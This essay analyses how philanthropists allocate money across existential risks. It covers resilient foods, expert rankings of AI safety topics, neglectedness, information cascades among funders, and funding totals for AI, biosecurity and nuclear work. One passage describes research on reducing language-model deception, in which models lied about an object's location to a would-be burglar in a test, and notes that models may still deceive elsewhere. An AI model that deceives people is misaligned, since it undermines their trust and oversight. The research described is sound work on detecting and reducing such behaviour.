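### Food after a global catastrophe

Soot from a large nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, as could an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. Founders Pledge found few grants for preparing the food supply for such disasters. Open Philanthropy gave Penn State University about $3.2 million, mostly for a four-year project on foods that could grow in those conditions, and various donors gave the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) about $1.3 million between 2017 and 2022.

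David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, has argued with several colleagues that this is a serious mistake. Using probabilistic models, they estimate that the next dollar spent on "resilient foods", which need little or no sunlight, probably does more for humanity's long-term future than the next dollar spent on AI safety. The models multiply estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, how likely it is to do permanent damage, and how much preparation would help. Several of these estimates come from the judgement of researchers, including one of the modellers, and ALLFED would be an obvious recipient of the money.

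Resilient foods would matter much less if a nuclear war cooled the planet only slightly, and it is uncertain how much cooling a war would cause. Founders Pledge describes models of nuclear winter as controversial and highly politicised, and cites a long exchange between two groups of modellers who disagree about them.

Experts disagree even more about permanent damage. In a comment on Todd's post, Toby Ord said his working assumption for risks like nuclear war was that a collapse of civilisation is about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. Under that assumption, direct extinction and permanent collapse contribute equally to the risk. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that Ord must put the chance of direct extinction from nuclear war at about 5 in a million a year. Grilo's own estimate was 843,000 times lower.

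This disagreement changes estimates of cost-effectiveness by the same factor. Suppose $100 million for food preparation would halve the chance that nuclear war causes extinction directly. Ord's figure implies a chance of 0.05% over a century, so the programme would cost $4 billion for each percentage point of extinction risk removed. On Grilo's figure, each point would cost 843,000 times as much. A better estimate of how well the foods work could not make up for a gap that large.

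People also disagree about the chance of recovery. A commenter called Arepo argued that survivors might lack cheap fuel, plastics and phosphorus, and so spend far longer at a dangerous stage of development. Ord thought that rebuilding would probably be easier and faster than building civilisation the first time. If Arepo is right, preventing collapse and work on food are both worth more than Ord's figures imply.

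The case for food preparation looks more robust to someone who mainly wants to save lives. Suppose a famine that would kill a billion people has a 1% chance of happening while the preparations last, and a $100 million programme would save 1% of those people. The programme would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. If the famine were ten times less likely, the cost would be $10,000 each. These figures are invented, but they don't depend on whether a nuclear war could cause extinction. A funder could therefore reasonably support food preparation without accepting that it protects the long-term future better than AI safety does.

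### Topics within AI safety

Experts have ranked approaches within AI safety more systematically than in most other causes. For its *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 technical research topics on importance and tractability. It then multiplied the two ratings to measure each topic's "promise". Each specialist rated only some of the topics, so each topic's score is based on fewer than 53 opinions.

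The *Expert Survey* rated early warning and monitoring of AI risks highly. Its most promising topics included tests for specific dangerous abilities (such as deception, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons), research on how new abilities emerge as AI systems grow, and better oversight of AI agents, which act with some independence.

IAPS warns that newcomers and funders without such a ranking may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing kinds of research. The ranking alone can't show that they do. IAPS's definition of promise leaves out neglectedness, so a topic can rank highly and already have plenty of researchers. For example, AI companies and government institutes already test for dangerous abilities, so the next researcher may achieve less there than on a topic with a lower score. Comparing promise with current effort would require a count of the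 researchers working on each of the 105 topics.

Without such a count, the best evidence is people's impressions. From his conversations in early 2024, Todd thought it plausible that the field focused somewhat too much on misalignment, compared with misuse and the concentration of power. He also found very little work on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted. The field has changed a lot since then, and some of these gaps may have closed. IAPS covered only technical research, so its ranking couldn't show a gap in work on topics such as the politics of concentrated power.

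Chris Leong, a commenter, thought most attempts to prevent concentrated power would probably do net harm, because they would spread powerful technology to people nobody could defend against. If he was right, researchers had a good reason to avoid this work.

Researchers can ask experts directly about the value of further spending. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts chose both the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and a workshop of 14 people helped refine and score them. Asking about cost-effectiveness is more useful to a funder than asking only about importance, since an important problem can be a poor use of the next dollar. But specialists may share the habits that caused the neglect, and tend to give high scores to the kinds of work they know.

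### Two ways to misuse neglectedness

A funder who learns about these gaps can overcorrect. One of two common mistakes that Hendrycks and Mazeika name is to judge an entire field by a test designed for the next researcher.

Suppose 100 researchers work on two problems, 90 on A and 10 on B. Returns are logarithmic, with weights of 6 for A and 4 for B, so the best split is 60 to 40. The next researcher would achieve 4/10 on B but only 6/90 on A, a sixth as much, so one person choosing a career should pick B. Moving 30 people from A to B would produce the best split, but if 80 move at once, the split becomes 10 to 90, which is worse than the original.

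Hendrycks and Mazeika say for this reason that the framework of importance, neglectedness and tractability isn't a suitable guide for research communities, influential thinkers or grantmakers. This goes a little too far, because grantmakers can still use the framework if they recalculate as they move money and stop when the marginal returns are equal.

The other mistake is to let neglectedness outweigh importance and tractability. Neglectedness is often the easiest of the three to estimate, so people dismiss a problem just because others already work on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rough ratings of 12 AI safety problems, from one to three points on each factor, show why this is a mistake. The products in this table are only illustrative, because a rating of two doesn't mean twice as much as a rating of one.

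| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems honest | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Using AI to defend computers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Teaching AI systems to cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Resisting inputs designed to fool AI systems | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Understanding how AI systems work inside | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

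Cooperation ranks above anomaly detection on neglectedness alone, but the product of the ratings puts anomaly detection ahead because researchers can make more progress on it. The ratings date from 2022, and Hendrycks and Mazeika expected them to change.

### Work that others tried and abandoned

Some work is neglected because people tried it and it failed. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of researchers who tried decades ago to build image recognition from applied mathematics and then gave up. Someone who counted only the people working on that method today would find it extremely neglected.

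The reply matters because a funder often can't tell new approaches from abandoned ones. Suppose she has a list of 100 approaches that nobody is working on. Fifty are new and have a 10% chance of success each. Researchers have already abandoned the other 50, which have a 1% chance each. If she picks at random, her chance of success is 5.5%. If she first asks a few experienced researchers what they have tried, and then picks a new approach, her chance is 10%, which could nearly double the value of her grant.

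Those conversations are necessary because failures go unpublished. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) is an exception. While developing a program to detect rising topics in biomedicine, Gracia tried 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them, and reports that none came close to his final method. Other researchers can now skip that search. But an approach that failed in the past may work later. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, disappointed researchers more than once before faster computers and larger datasets made them work. A funder should find out why an approach failed and whether that reason still applies.

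### Do science funders pick rising topics early?

Gracia also used his program to examine how eight large research funders choose topics. Each June from 2017 to 2022, the program selected 20 topics from candidates in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. He counted a topic as having risen if, three years later, it appeared in at least 100 papers a year and in at least three times as many as in the year before the selection. He counted a funder as supporting a topic if the topic's exact name appeared in the title or description of an earlier grant.

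For each funder, he compared all the candidate topics it had supported with the topics, up to 20 a year, that it had named in the most grants.

| Who chose | Share that rose, all supported candidates | Share that rose, most-funded topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 25.5% | 28.8% |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 24.7% | 35.8% |
| European Commission | 27.0% | 35.8% |
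| French National Research Agency | 25.2% | 27.4% |
| US National Science Foundation | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| Gates Foundation | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Chance | 20.2% | 22.3% |
| Gracia's program | – | 70.8% |

Most funders did only slightly better than chance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative did better mainly through one successful bet on studying single cells, and its sample was small.

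The funders were not slow, however. NIH had named 56 of the program's 63 rising topics in grants, typically almost five years before the program selected them. But NIH has over a million yearly grant records since 2010, so it would probably have named most topics early even without foresight. Very early funding may also be riskier. Of the topics that Wellcome first funded at least five years before the selection date, 18.2% rose, compared with 31.9% of those it first funded in the two years before that date, but the difference could be due to chance.

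Several features of the study favour the program. Gracia developed it when he already knew the results for 2017–2022, he has a financial interest in the company that sells its lists, and he hasn't published how it works. Grants often describe a topic without using its exact name, so his matching misses some of what funders supported. He has sealed new predictions to be judged in 2029 and 2030, which will be a fairer test.

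A more basic problem is that the program had removed most of the unpromising topics before the comparison began. About 20% of Gracia's candidates rose, compared with only 1.4% of all the topics in his data. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well funders avoid unpromising topics, and the finding that they barely beat chance applies only to choices among topics that already looked promising.

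The test also measures how much a topic grew rather than how valuable it was, so a useless topic counts as a success if it became fashionable. If funders had neglected research on limiting nuclear war for 50 years, the test would have counted them as right to ignore it.

### A deliberate search for neglected approaches

AE Studio, an American software company, tries to correct for neglect by supporting AI alignment research that it considers promising but that few others pursue. It reasons that the field is young and may not have found its best ideas yet. It expects most of these approaches to fail but hopes that a few will prove very valuable.

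One of its projects, "self-other overlap", borrows from research on empathy. The researchers trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and text about others, reasoning that deception depends on distinguishing self from others. In a simple test, a model was asked by a would-be burglar which room held a valuable object, and the trained models lied much less often. This unusual idea produced a real result, but a model that stops lying in a short scenario may still deceive people in other situations, and a more capable model might respond differently to the training.

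A few successes can't show whether looking for neglected approaches is a good strategy, because any large enough search will produce some. Gracia's method suggests a better test. Before funding neglected approaches, AE Studio could publish a list of them and a list of equally promising but popular ones, and decide what would count as success. After several years, outside researchers could compare the progress per dollar on each list.

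## Do funders and researchers copy one another?

A funder who can't evaluate every applicant may look at what other funders have chosen. Copying them can be sensible for her but leave the whole field worse informed, because a copied decision adds no new evidence.

### How a cascade starts

In what economists call an information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier decisions and ignores their own private evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently developed another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

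In a version of their model for grants, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and funders consider it one after another. Each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier funders decided, but not why.

The first funder follows her own verdict. If the second funder's verdict agrees with her decision, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both fund the project. The chance that it is good is then about 75%. A third funder who privately judges it bad should lower that chance only to 57%, so she funds it anyway. Later funders can't infer her verdict from her decision, so the fourth funder and everybody after him are in the same position as she was. Two early refusals would start a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two funders disagree, the third is in the same position as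 the first.

For funders with accuracy p, the chances after two decisions are:

- a correct cascade: p(1 + p)/2
- a wrong cascade: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2
- no cascade yet: p(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the chances of a correct cascade, a wrong cascade and a disagreement are 59.5%, 19.5% and 21%. Since a disagreement only restarts the process, 19.5/79 of cascades, or about 25%, end up wrong. A cascade of any length is therefore only slightly more reliable than one funder alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of nine funders with independent verdicts would be wrong about 10% of the time.

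An outsider could badly overestimate the evidence behind a popular project. If nine funders had each independently judged it good, the odds in its favour would be about 2,000 to 1. If the same nine had funded it in a cascade that began with the first two, the odds would be only 3 to 1.

A cascade can end with only a little new evidence because it rests on so little. Suppose somebody publishes an evaluation, also 70% accurate, that finds the project bad. The chance that the project is good falls from 75% to 57%, and the next funder who privately agrees with the evaluation will refuse to fund it. Conformity that depends on punishing dissenters is harder to break and tends to strengthen as more people join.

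A project that needs only one funder can still be harmed when funders copy one another's rejections. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a paper that is submitted to one journal after another, with each referee learning of the earlier rejections. An acceptance ends the process, so only a cascade of rejections can form. If a good project approached funders in this way, and each judged it with the same 70% accuracy, it would have a 19.5% chance of never being funded, however many it asked.

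Neill cites Anderson and Holt's 1997 laboratory experiments on cascades, in which people took turns guessing which urn a ball had come from. Real funders reveal more than a yes or no, because they explain some of their grants, talk to one another and choose how much to give. If everybody in the model could see earlier verdicts as well as decisions, a long enough series of contrary verdicts would correct a wrong start. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), concludes that learning from others can combine information efficiently or, in a cascade, stop altogether.

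### A dominant funder

When one funder is much larger than the rest, others may treat its grants as proof of quality, or let it decide for them entirely. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving now runs funds for particular subjects and invites outside donors with more than $250,000 a year to join them. These donors aren't in a cascade, since they have openly chosen an adviser. But if ten donors join one fund, each grant still depends on a single judgement, and a mistake in it affects all their money.

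A dominant funder can also influence researchers before they apply. In its call for technical AI safety proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas. A star marked its favourites, and a dagger marked areas where it would set a high bar. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star.

This guidance is useful to people about to spend weeks on an application, but it could also lead many researchers to choose the same topic, even if none of them copied a colleague or changed their mind about what matters. An outsider who took the number of researchers on a starred topic as independent evidence of its importance would be counting the funder's opinion many times.

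### Agreement without copying

If ten funders all support the same project, a list of their grants won't show whether they copied one another. Nine of them may have copied the first. Or all ten may have relied on the same report. If that report has a 70% chance of being right, there is a 30% chance that all ten are wrong, even if none knows what the others did. They may also all support the project because they want the goodwill of the same government.

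Neill distinguishes informational cascades from reputational ones, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model in which managers imitate earlier managers to appear competent. A grantmaker might similarly fund a popular project despite private doubts because they expect less blame for a shared failure, and publishing better evidence would not remove that fear of blame.

A researcher trying to identify copying would need to know what funders thought before they learned of one another's decisions. She could ask funders to score a proposal, tell a randomly chosen half that a respected funder had already supported it, and then ask everyone to score it again. If the scores rose more in the half that was told, the other funder's decision had influenced them. That influence might still be reasonable, since a respected funder's grant is evidence that the proposal is good.

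Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came close to running the first half of this experiment. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* describes a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease that they helped a US medical school run. Each of 142 evaluators was randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals and scored them from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, so they couldn't copy one another's scores.

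The evaluators' scores varied widely, and differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation. But the evaluators shared a tendency to give lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because evaluators were assigned at random, this difference can be attributed to closeness. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more faults.

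The evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. In the main analysis, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. This estimate assumes a linear relationship, but a little more novelty helped ordinary proposals, and the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of expected rank for each standard deviation of novelty.

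The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the analysis used only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough background data. They also can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average. If the penalty is a mistake, adding independent reviewers wouldn't remove it, because averaging their scores reduces random errors but not an error they share. A funder worried about missing unusual ideas would have to change the criteria or the kind of reviewer.

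### When a leading scientist dies

A respected person can also affect what others work on without judging their proposals. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined this using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

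After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everybody else rose by 8.6%. That rise was about 38% for papers in the top 1% by citations, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health followed the same pattern.

Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics but drew more on ideas from elsewhere, and they generally didn't overturn the star's findings. Azoulay and colleagues saw little sign that living stars kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Some evidence also suggests that a close-knit group of surviving collaborators could keep newcomers out, especially if its members influenced grants or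 publications.

The study doesn't show that a field is better off without its star, because Azoulay and colleagues left the star's own papers out of the counts. A subfield may have lost more through the death than the newcomers brought. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. Because the life sciences have thousands of small, fairly separate subfields, Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the findings to sciences organised differently. In a young field with a few dozen researchers, a prominent person may attract more people than she deters. Still, the results make it plausible that deference leaves good work undone even when nobody has refused to fund it.

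### Keeping several approaches alive

If everyone chooses the approach that looks best, the community may neglect another that deserves some effort. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a scientific community can do better when some members pursue the less promising theory or method.

An invented example shows why. Twenty researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods can solve it. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right one, and B has 40%. Each person who uses the right method has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. If all twenty use A, the chance that somebody solves the problem is 53%. If twelve use A and eight use B, it is 66%, the highest chance any split can give. But if each researcher picks the method more likely to be right, all twenty will choose A.

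Kitcher suggested that ambition can improve how researchers divide their effort. Suppose researchers want personal credit, and those who succeed share it equally on average. If all twenty work on A, each has a 2.6% chance of the credit, while the first to switch to B has a 4% chance. Researchers keep switching until the split is 15 to 5, which gives the community a 64% chance of success. A dominant funder could remove this incentive by paying only for A, or could pay for the best split directly.

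In Kitcher's problem the researchers know the odds. Kevin Zollman (2007) modelled groups that have to learn them. Each researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods. The old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the researchers don't know whether the new one is better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and their neighbours'. If everybody gives up on the new method, nobody produces any more evidence about it, so the group never discovers its mistake.

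Groups with more connections between members agreed sooner but were more often wrong. When everybody sees all the results, an unlucky run can lead the whole group to abandon the better method at once. When people see only a few neighbours' results, some keep using it longer, and their later successes can lead the others to return to it.

Funders should still share their reasons, as recommended earlier, but even a field that shares all its results can benefit from a few people who continue with an unpopular approach. Sharing helps in the cascade model because people already have evidence that they fail to pass on. In Zollman's model, people get evidence about a method only by using it.

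*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) used a later version of the model and found that stubborn initial beliefs could also preserve a mixture of approaches. But when stubborn beliefs were combined with limited communication, the mixture lasted indefinitely and the group never settled on the better option. Diversity is useful when it lasts long enough for the group to test the options and then ends.

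Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far the result depends on Zollman's choice of numbers. They raised the new method's success rate to up to 70%, used up to 6,000 trials per round and simulated groups of 4 to 100 people, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the methods. In the other cases, they merely slowed learning.

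Existential-risk research often has few people and very little feedback, much like the conditions in which isolating researchers helped in the model. But the approaches may differ in value by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knows the success rates well enough to say whether the model's result applies to this field, so it is poor grounds for telling researchers to talk less. Paying a few teams to continue with a less popular approach seems a safer way to get the same benefit.

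The standard historical example of one widely read result misleading a field has also weakened. Philosophers often say that researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation of peptic ulcers, which later proved correct, because the physician Eddy Palmer reported in 1954 that he could find no bacteria in the human stomach. The medical literature of the preceding decade suggests that they had already abandoned it.

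The broader idea that groups should explore several options before they agree has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different ways of improving group decisions work by keeping more solutions under consideration for a time. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is the decisive factor. Both rely heavily on models, and a foundation could not use either to decide what fraction of its budget to spend on unpopular approaches.

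### When following others is sensible

Copying saves funders the work of evaluating projects themselves. In the cascade model, once two funders have supported a project, a third funder's own verdict can't change her decision. If reaching that verdict costs $5,000 of staff time, spending the money won't improve her own grant. It could still be worth spending if she published the result, because later funders could use it. But she would bear the cost while others got most of the benefit, so funders will tend to do too little independent evaluation even when none of them makes a mistake.

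Following a better-informed leader can also improve decisions. Suppose a large foundation with specialist staff is right 90% of the time and a small donor 70%. When their independent judgements conflict, the foundation will be right in about 79% of cases, so the donor should follow it. It would take three such donors, judging independently and all disagreeing with the foundation, to outweigh its view. The foundation is right about as often as a majority vote of nine such donors judging independently.

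The donor will find it hard to know who deserves that much trust. An investor can check a fund manager's returns, but a funder who tries to prevent a rare catastrophe may never learn whether a grant worked. Staff numbers and confidence are weak substitutes for a record of correct decisions. The donor also has to ask whether the foundation shares her values, since the best judge of how to prevent extinction may give little weight to the smaller disasters she cares about.

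Some projects need several funders to make the same choice. If a laboratory needs at least $10 million to open, five funders with $2 million each achieve nothing by supporting five different laboratories. A first grant to one laboratory can persuade the other funders that it will raise the rest. Funders who follow that grant are coordinating, and they would all do worse if each chose independently.

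### When one optimist is enough

Independent judgement also carries a risk when one person's approval is enough for a project to go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several people with the same goals can each release a piece of information, and each estimates how much good releasing it would do. Even if their estimates are right on average, the person with the highest estimate determines whether it is released. The more people there are, the more likely at least one of them is to overestimate the benefit enough to release harmful information.

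The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose five funders, each right 70% of the time, consider a project that any one of them could pay for.

| Rule | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a bad project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay, and all judge independently | 99.8% | 83% |
| Any one can pay, but each knows of earlier refusals | 80.5% | 40.5% |
| At least three of the five must approve, judging independently | 84% | 16% |

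When funders decide independently, a good project is almost certain to find money, but a bad one is nearly as likely to. If good and bad projects are equally common, independent funding is better than a majority vote only when the benefit of a good project is more than about four times the harm of a bad one. An unusual but harmless theory project could easily meet that standard. Research that might give instructions to terrorists probably wouldn't, because it could do enormous harm.

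Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position move towards the group's judgement, for instance by discussing the decision, asking why nobody else has acted, or letting a majority decide. Funders can follow this advice and still avoid a cascade if they form their judgements separately before deciding together. The majority rule in the table works this way, and it is better in both columns than letting funders react to one another's refusals.

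Giving every funder a veto would instead block too many good projects. With the same accuracy, all five funders would approve a good project only 17% of the time, and the most pessimistic funder would decide.

### Funders who wait for one another

A project can also go unfunded when every funder agrees that it is good. Suppose it costs $100,000, and two funders each believe it would do as much good as $150,000 spent elsewhere. Each would rather the other paid. A funder gains by paying only if the chance that nobody else will pay exceeds two thirds. If the funders can't communicate, a stable outcome is for each to decline to pay two thirds of the time, so the project gets nothing 44% of the time. With five interested funders, that rises to 60%. This resembles the bystander apathy that Yudkowsky described.

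The blogger thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, objects to donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" and pay only when a project would otherwise collapse. He calls this "defecting", a term from game theory for exploiting other people's cooperation. He also thinks it rewards charities for putting their most valuable work at risk, because those that protect it look as though they can do without the next donation.

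The donors he criticises have a reasonable case. If another funder really would pay, a donor's dollar only replaces that funder's and doesn't help the project, so the donor could use it elsewhere. This ordinary calculation of marginal return fails when several funders make it about one another, because each then relies on money that nobody has promised. They could avoid the problem by sharing their plans or agreeing to split the cost.

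Donors can also have reason to give sooner if they expect others to give later. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reasoned that if many new donors would soon arrive, his donations would do more good before they came.

### Evidence from existential-risk funders

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people do AI safety grantmaking, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With so few grantmakers, a few early decisions could have a large effect. The direct evidence on whether they copy one another is mostly testimony.

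The most relevant evidence comes from thezvi, who has three times recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk. He didn't have time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb, which makes copying tempting. He advises donors to use knowledge that others lack, partly to avoid information cascades and partly to give unfamiliar projects "social proof". He also warns that if a project looks obviously good and still needs money, other funders may have had a reason to pass it over. His warning shows how an experienced evaluator might treat earlier refusals as evidence, but he describes no case in which a cascade sent money to the wrong place.

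Funders may also make similar choices for reasons other than copying. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves the interests of the AI company Anthropic. Her accusation concerns a shared interest, and Transformer, which reported it, disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of staff had limited its technical AI safety grants, and that the organisation had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If few such projects exist, careful funders will often choose the same ones.

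Hazell's description of grantmaking is also some evidence against simple copying. He says grantmakers do much more than evaluate the proposals they receive, including looking for founders and helping to create new projects. But he is describing his own profession, and a grantmaker who starts one project independently may still copy others on the next.

Public grant records would help only a little in determining whether funders copy one another. They might show that one funder often supports organisations a year after another does. The second funder could be copying the first, but it could also have reached the same conclusion more slowly or waited until the first grant ran out.

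## Is the present concentration on AI a sign of bias?

Grant records show that philanthropists who want to reduce existential risk now give far more to work on AI than to work on pandemics or nuclear war, though the records can't show who copied whom.

### Money and staff by cause

The largest funder publishes its own totals, which appear in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

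| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the whole year | Over $150 million by about the start of September | – |

The AI figures cover technical safety, security and field-building. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The balance between AI and biosecurity barely moved from 2024 to 2025, because both budgets roughly doubled. AI's growth has mainly reduced the share going to other causes, such as global health. According to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), the funder directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*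 (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, which would bring AI's share to about half.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is more concentrated. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the fund's 89 recipients by the work their websites describe. Of about $34 million, 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Only about $161,000 went to all other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. The sorting is rough because some groups work on two causes, but no reasonable correction would change the pattern.

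The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders across AI safety, whose giving adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and a projected $1.8 billion in 2026, based on stated plans and half-year totals. Both figures count some money twice because some of these funders give to one another. The bulletin also lists about 110 full-time staff, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. That is well above Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, perhaps because it includes staff who don't choose grants. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 1,000 people worked on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on each of many other risks.

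Adding pledges to grants would make the total much larger but much less meaningful. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit foundation received a stake worth $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The foundation has since committed to invest at least $1 billion within a year across disease research, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The bulletin forecasts that about $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. Even this figure can't be neatly assigned to one cause, because the foundation's AI resilience work includes biosecurity.

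Figures for nuclear philanthropy are older. Funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that draws on a database of foundation giving. Ruhl later estimated it at about $32 million a year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, is worth up to $160 million, equal to five years of nuclear philanthropy at that rate.

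### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

Nuclear work is a small part of the portfolio partly because its biggest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, left. The foundation had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014, according to *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* by the Arms Control Association, itself a recipient. In 2021 the foundation announced a last round of grants. It spent over $30 million on them between 2020 and 2023 and planned to leave the field when they ended, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*.

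An evaluation in 2020 had found that the grantees were doing well. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* credits them with making credible policy proposals, achieving small reductions in the world's nuclear material, and helping to keep governments talking. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goal of a stabilised nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

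That is a weak reason for leaving, because a programme can miss an ambitious target and still reduce risk more cheaply than anything else a foundation could fund. MacArthur may well have had better uses for the money, but the evaluation's finding about the target doesn't show that. The decision resembles the preference for removing a risk over reducing it.

Nuclear philanthropy had fallen by two thirds from its 2018 level before AI funding came near its present size, and MacArthur's stated reasons for cutting its nuclear funding had nothing to do with AI. Both facts make it harder to argue that enthusiasm for AI has taken money from nuclear work.

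### What governments add

Governments spend much more on nuclear and biological risks than philanthropists do. In fiscal year 2024, the US Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration roughly $2.5 billion for nonproliferation, which includes securing nuclear material and detecting smuggling. Congress also gave about $1.8 billion to BARDA and Project BioShield, which develop and buy medicines and vaccines against pandemics and biological attacks.

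Government spending on AI safety is far smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, has about £66 million a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

### New wealth from AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company, its founders and its employees have promised to give away much of this wealth.

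| Money | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the seven co-founders' shares | $112 billion | Personal pledges |
| 5% of the company, for a new Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Company commitment |
| Both of these plus the matching programme for employees' gifts | $300 billion, or 20% of the company | Combined commitments |
| Extra giving per year if Anthropic and OpenAI both list | $37–40 billion | Projection |

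None of this money has been granted yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made the yearly projection by assuming that donors would spend a tenth of their new charitable assets each year.

Much of the fund's money may never go to existential risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists its possible uses as donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups, and help for workers affected by AI. The board may give the fund another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline.

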